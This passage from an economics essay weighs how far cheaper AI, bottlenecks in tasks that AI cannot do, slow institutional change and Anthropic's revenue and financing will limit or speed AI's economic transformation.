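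These studies cover a period before the best models of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can do for a firm now. Even with better models, the benefits could take years to appear. A company that spends a year training its staff and connecting AI to its records pays immediately and gets the extra output later, so its measured productivity may fall at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives the example of factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The owners gained little while they kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

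### Making present abilities cheap

Present abilities could matter much more once they cost less. Genewein and colleagues compare this prospect to the mechanization of physical work and call it "cognitive industrialization." They multiply the yearly gains from hardware (1.5-fold) and algorithms (threefold) and round the result, 4.5, down to a fourfold fall in cost each year. If a piece of work costs C today, then after t years it costs

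C ÷ 4^t

Six years at this rate divide the cost by 4⁶, or 4,096. The table shows the formula's results for a billion-dollar workload and for the computing OpenAI used on its mathematical problems in 2026, which Simon Willison valued at $15 million.

| Years from now | A $1 billion workload | OpenAI's $15 million of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62.5 million | $940,000 |
| 4 | $3.9 million | $59,000 |
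| 6 | $244,000 | $3,700 |
| 8 | $15,000 | $230 |
| 10 | $950 | $14 |

The calculation leaves out growth in spending, so it does not depend on investors staying enthusiastic. It also assumes no new abilities. If the cost only halved each year, the same reductions would take twice as long, and the billion-dollar workload would cost $244,000 after twelve years. Prices have recently fallen faster than the formula assumes, though partly because of competition between suppliers.

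Suppose a thorough search for faults in a company's software costs $10,000 with Quill. A bank would pay that, but a corner shop or a small town's water company would not. Six years later the same search costs about $2.50, and anyone can afford one every week. Genewein and colleagues mention other work that would become cheap, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language and looking for new uses for existing drugs.

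The industrial revolution began partly in this way. An Indian hand spinner took about 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while the power-assisted machines of the 1790s required about 300 hours of labour. Skilled hand spinners could make thread at least as fine, but the machines transformed the industry because they made ordinary thread cheap enough for a mass market.

The table is not a forecast of wealth, however. When the price of some work falls from $1 billion to $950, the economy gains whatever the work is worth to the people who can now afford it, and much of it may be worth very little to them. The economy does not gain the difference in price, because almost nobody was buying the work for $1 billion.

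Genewein and colleagues also recognize that some users will need the newest and most expensive models however cheap older ones become. A company defending its network gains little from a cheap model if its attackers have a better one. AI companies might also use much of the extra compute for research instead of selling it. These are reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly, but the effects would have to be very strong to keep AI work from becoming cheap.

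### The work that remains

The tasks that AI cannot do set a more serious limit. Suppose repairing a payroll program takes six hours of coding, plus four hours to find out what the customer wants and check that the new payslips make sense. A staff of 100 working 40-hour weeks completes 400 repairs a week.

Now suppose that Quill does all the coding instantly and for free. If the whole staff moves to the other task, they complete 1,000 repairs a week, or 2.5 times as many. Making Quill even cheaper or better at coding would add nothing more, because every repair still takes four hours of somebody's time. Most of the gain would come even if Quill only cut the coding from six hours to 36 minutes, since the staff could then complete about 870 repairs a week.

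When a product always needs the same mixture of tasks, and AI takes over a share s of the working time at no cost, output grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating half of the work therefore doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. On this formula, a system could meet Karnofsky's wage-based definition of transformative AI by doing the tasks behind just over half of the world's wages, yet only double what the world produces. If the doubling took ten years, the economy would grow by about 7% a year, more than twice its usual pace, and then slow down again. The industrial revolution, by contrast, began a rise in output per person that has continued for two centuries.

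The formula understates the gain by assuming that people keep buying the same mixture of products. When coding becomes free, customers may want more products that are mostly code, such as software written for a single family. But the formula also assumes that every programmer can move to the remaining task and do it well, which overstates the gain. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for limited switching between tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which fits an economic model to the history of American automation. They find that growth accelerates, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

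A model fitted to past automation may be a poor guide if AI automates tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Bottlenecks also encourage people to invent ways around them. In the 1790s, cheap thread made weavers scarce in Britain, and handloom weavers earned unusually good wages for a while. This gave mill owners a strong reason to invest in power looms, which eventually destroyed the weavers' trade. Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure to automate any task that still needs people.

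Whether that pressure succeeds depends on what the remaining tasks require. If a task needs only information that the model hasn't been given, a company can remove the bottleneck by connecting the model to the right files. If it needs judgment that people acquire over months in a particular job, the bottleneck is the way of learning that Sutskever says is missing, and cheaper copies of present models will not remove it.

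### How fast institutions can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative but think its effects will arrive as fast as people and organizations adapt. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo.

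They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In the payroll example, a program can test the repaired code, but no program can test whether Quill understood what a hesitant customer was asking for. If the gap keeps growing, AI will become extraordinarily good at one part of most jobs while people still limit how fast the whole job gets done. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 were poorly explained, which is good evidence that such a gap exists but weaker evidence that it will last.

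Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think this makes institutional reform urgent. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to decide who checks the results and who is liable for a mistake, however good the model is. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

People who expect a rapid transformation reply that adoption is slow because AI still lacks necessary abilities. Patel argued this in his December 2025 blog post, calling the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". He pointed out that firms hire people all the time without first redesigning themselves, and argued that an AI that could do a person's job would be easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and every copy would be as good as the one the company had tested. Aschenbrenner likewise expected a "drop-in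 remote worker" that would spare companies much of the effort of building AI into their procedures.

Anthropic's sales partly support this reply. Its revenue rose twelvefold in one year, which shows that firms can adopt AI very fast when it does something they want. Competition might also speed up adoption, as new companies organized around AI take customers from older ones. Sutskever similarly expects countries with rules friendlier to AI to grow faster.

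But much of Anthropic's growth has come from coding, where tests can check the work and customers are unusually comfortable with new software. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect AI to do best at this kind of work. The reply also depends on an AI that can learn a job as a new employee does. If scale only extends present abilities, AI won't be able to do that, and firms will have to rearrange the work around a machine that is very good at some of it, as they did with electric motors. The two sides therefore disagree less about how institutions behave than about whether AI will soon be able to fit into them unaided.

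### Whether revenue can pay for the next hundredfold increase

Useful AI might also lead to superintelligence by earning enough to pay for much larger models. Anthropic would need to spend around $1 trillion a year, about 26 times as much as now, to have a hundred times as much compute in 3.3 years. One year of that spending would exceed everything it has committed to spend so far.

Compute now costs Anthropic a little under 60% of its revenue. To keep that proportion, its revenue would also have to grow 26-fold, from a rate of $68 billion a year to about $1.8 trillion. That is more than Anthropic could earn as an ordinary software company, since the research firm Gartner expected the whole world to spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Anthropic could earn that much if its models did a substantial part of the world's office work, because employers pay tens of trillions of dollars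 a year in wages.

Reaching $1.8 trillion in 3.3 years would take growth of about 28% every quarter. Anthropic grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, so it is still ahead of that pace, though perhaps not for long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026) reports that the company expects to slow down. Anthropic may be able to save some money on compute, because in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

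Falling prices make the necessary revenue growth harder to reach. If the price of AI work fell fourfold a year along with its cost, customers would have to buy about eleven times as much each year to produce that growth. Anthropic has mostly avoided this problem so far. Price reductions and discounts cost it only about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Customers seem to keep moving to newer, more capable models instead of paying less for what they had before.

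They could not do that if new models stopped being much better. Rivals would catch up, customers would choose the cheapest supplier, and prices would fall with costs. Cognitive industrialization would then benefit almost everyone who uses AI but hurt the companies hoping to finance a hundredfold increase. Sutskever's doubt about profits looks well founded in that case.

Investors can make up the difference for a while. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though a small part of that went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, several of which sell Anthropic its chips and computing, agreed to invest another $26 billion. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit in September, so it could draw on about $250 billion in total. That would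 pay for six years of compute at its present rate, but only about three months at the rate a hundredfold increase requires. Borrowing may also become harder. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports concern that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data-centre developers.
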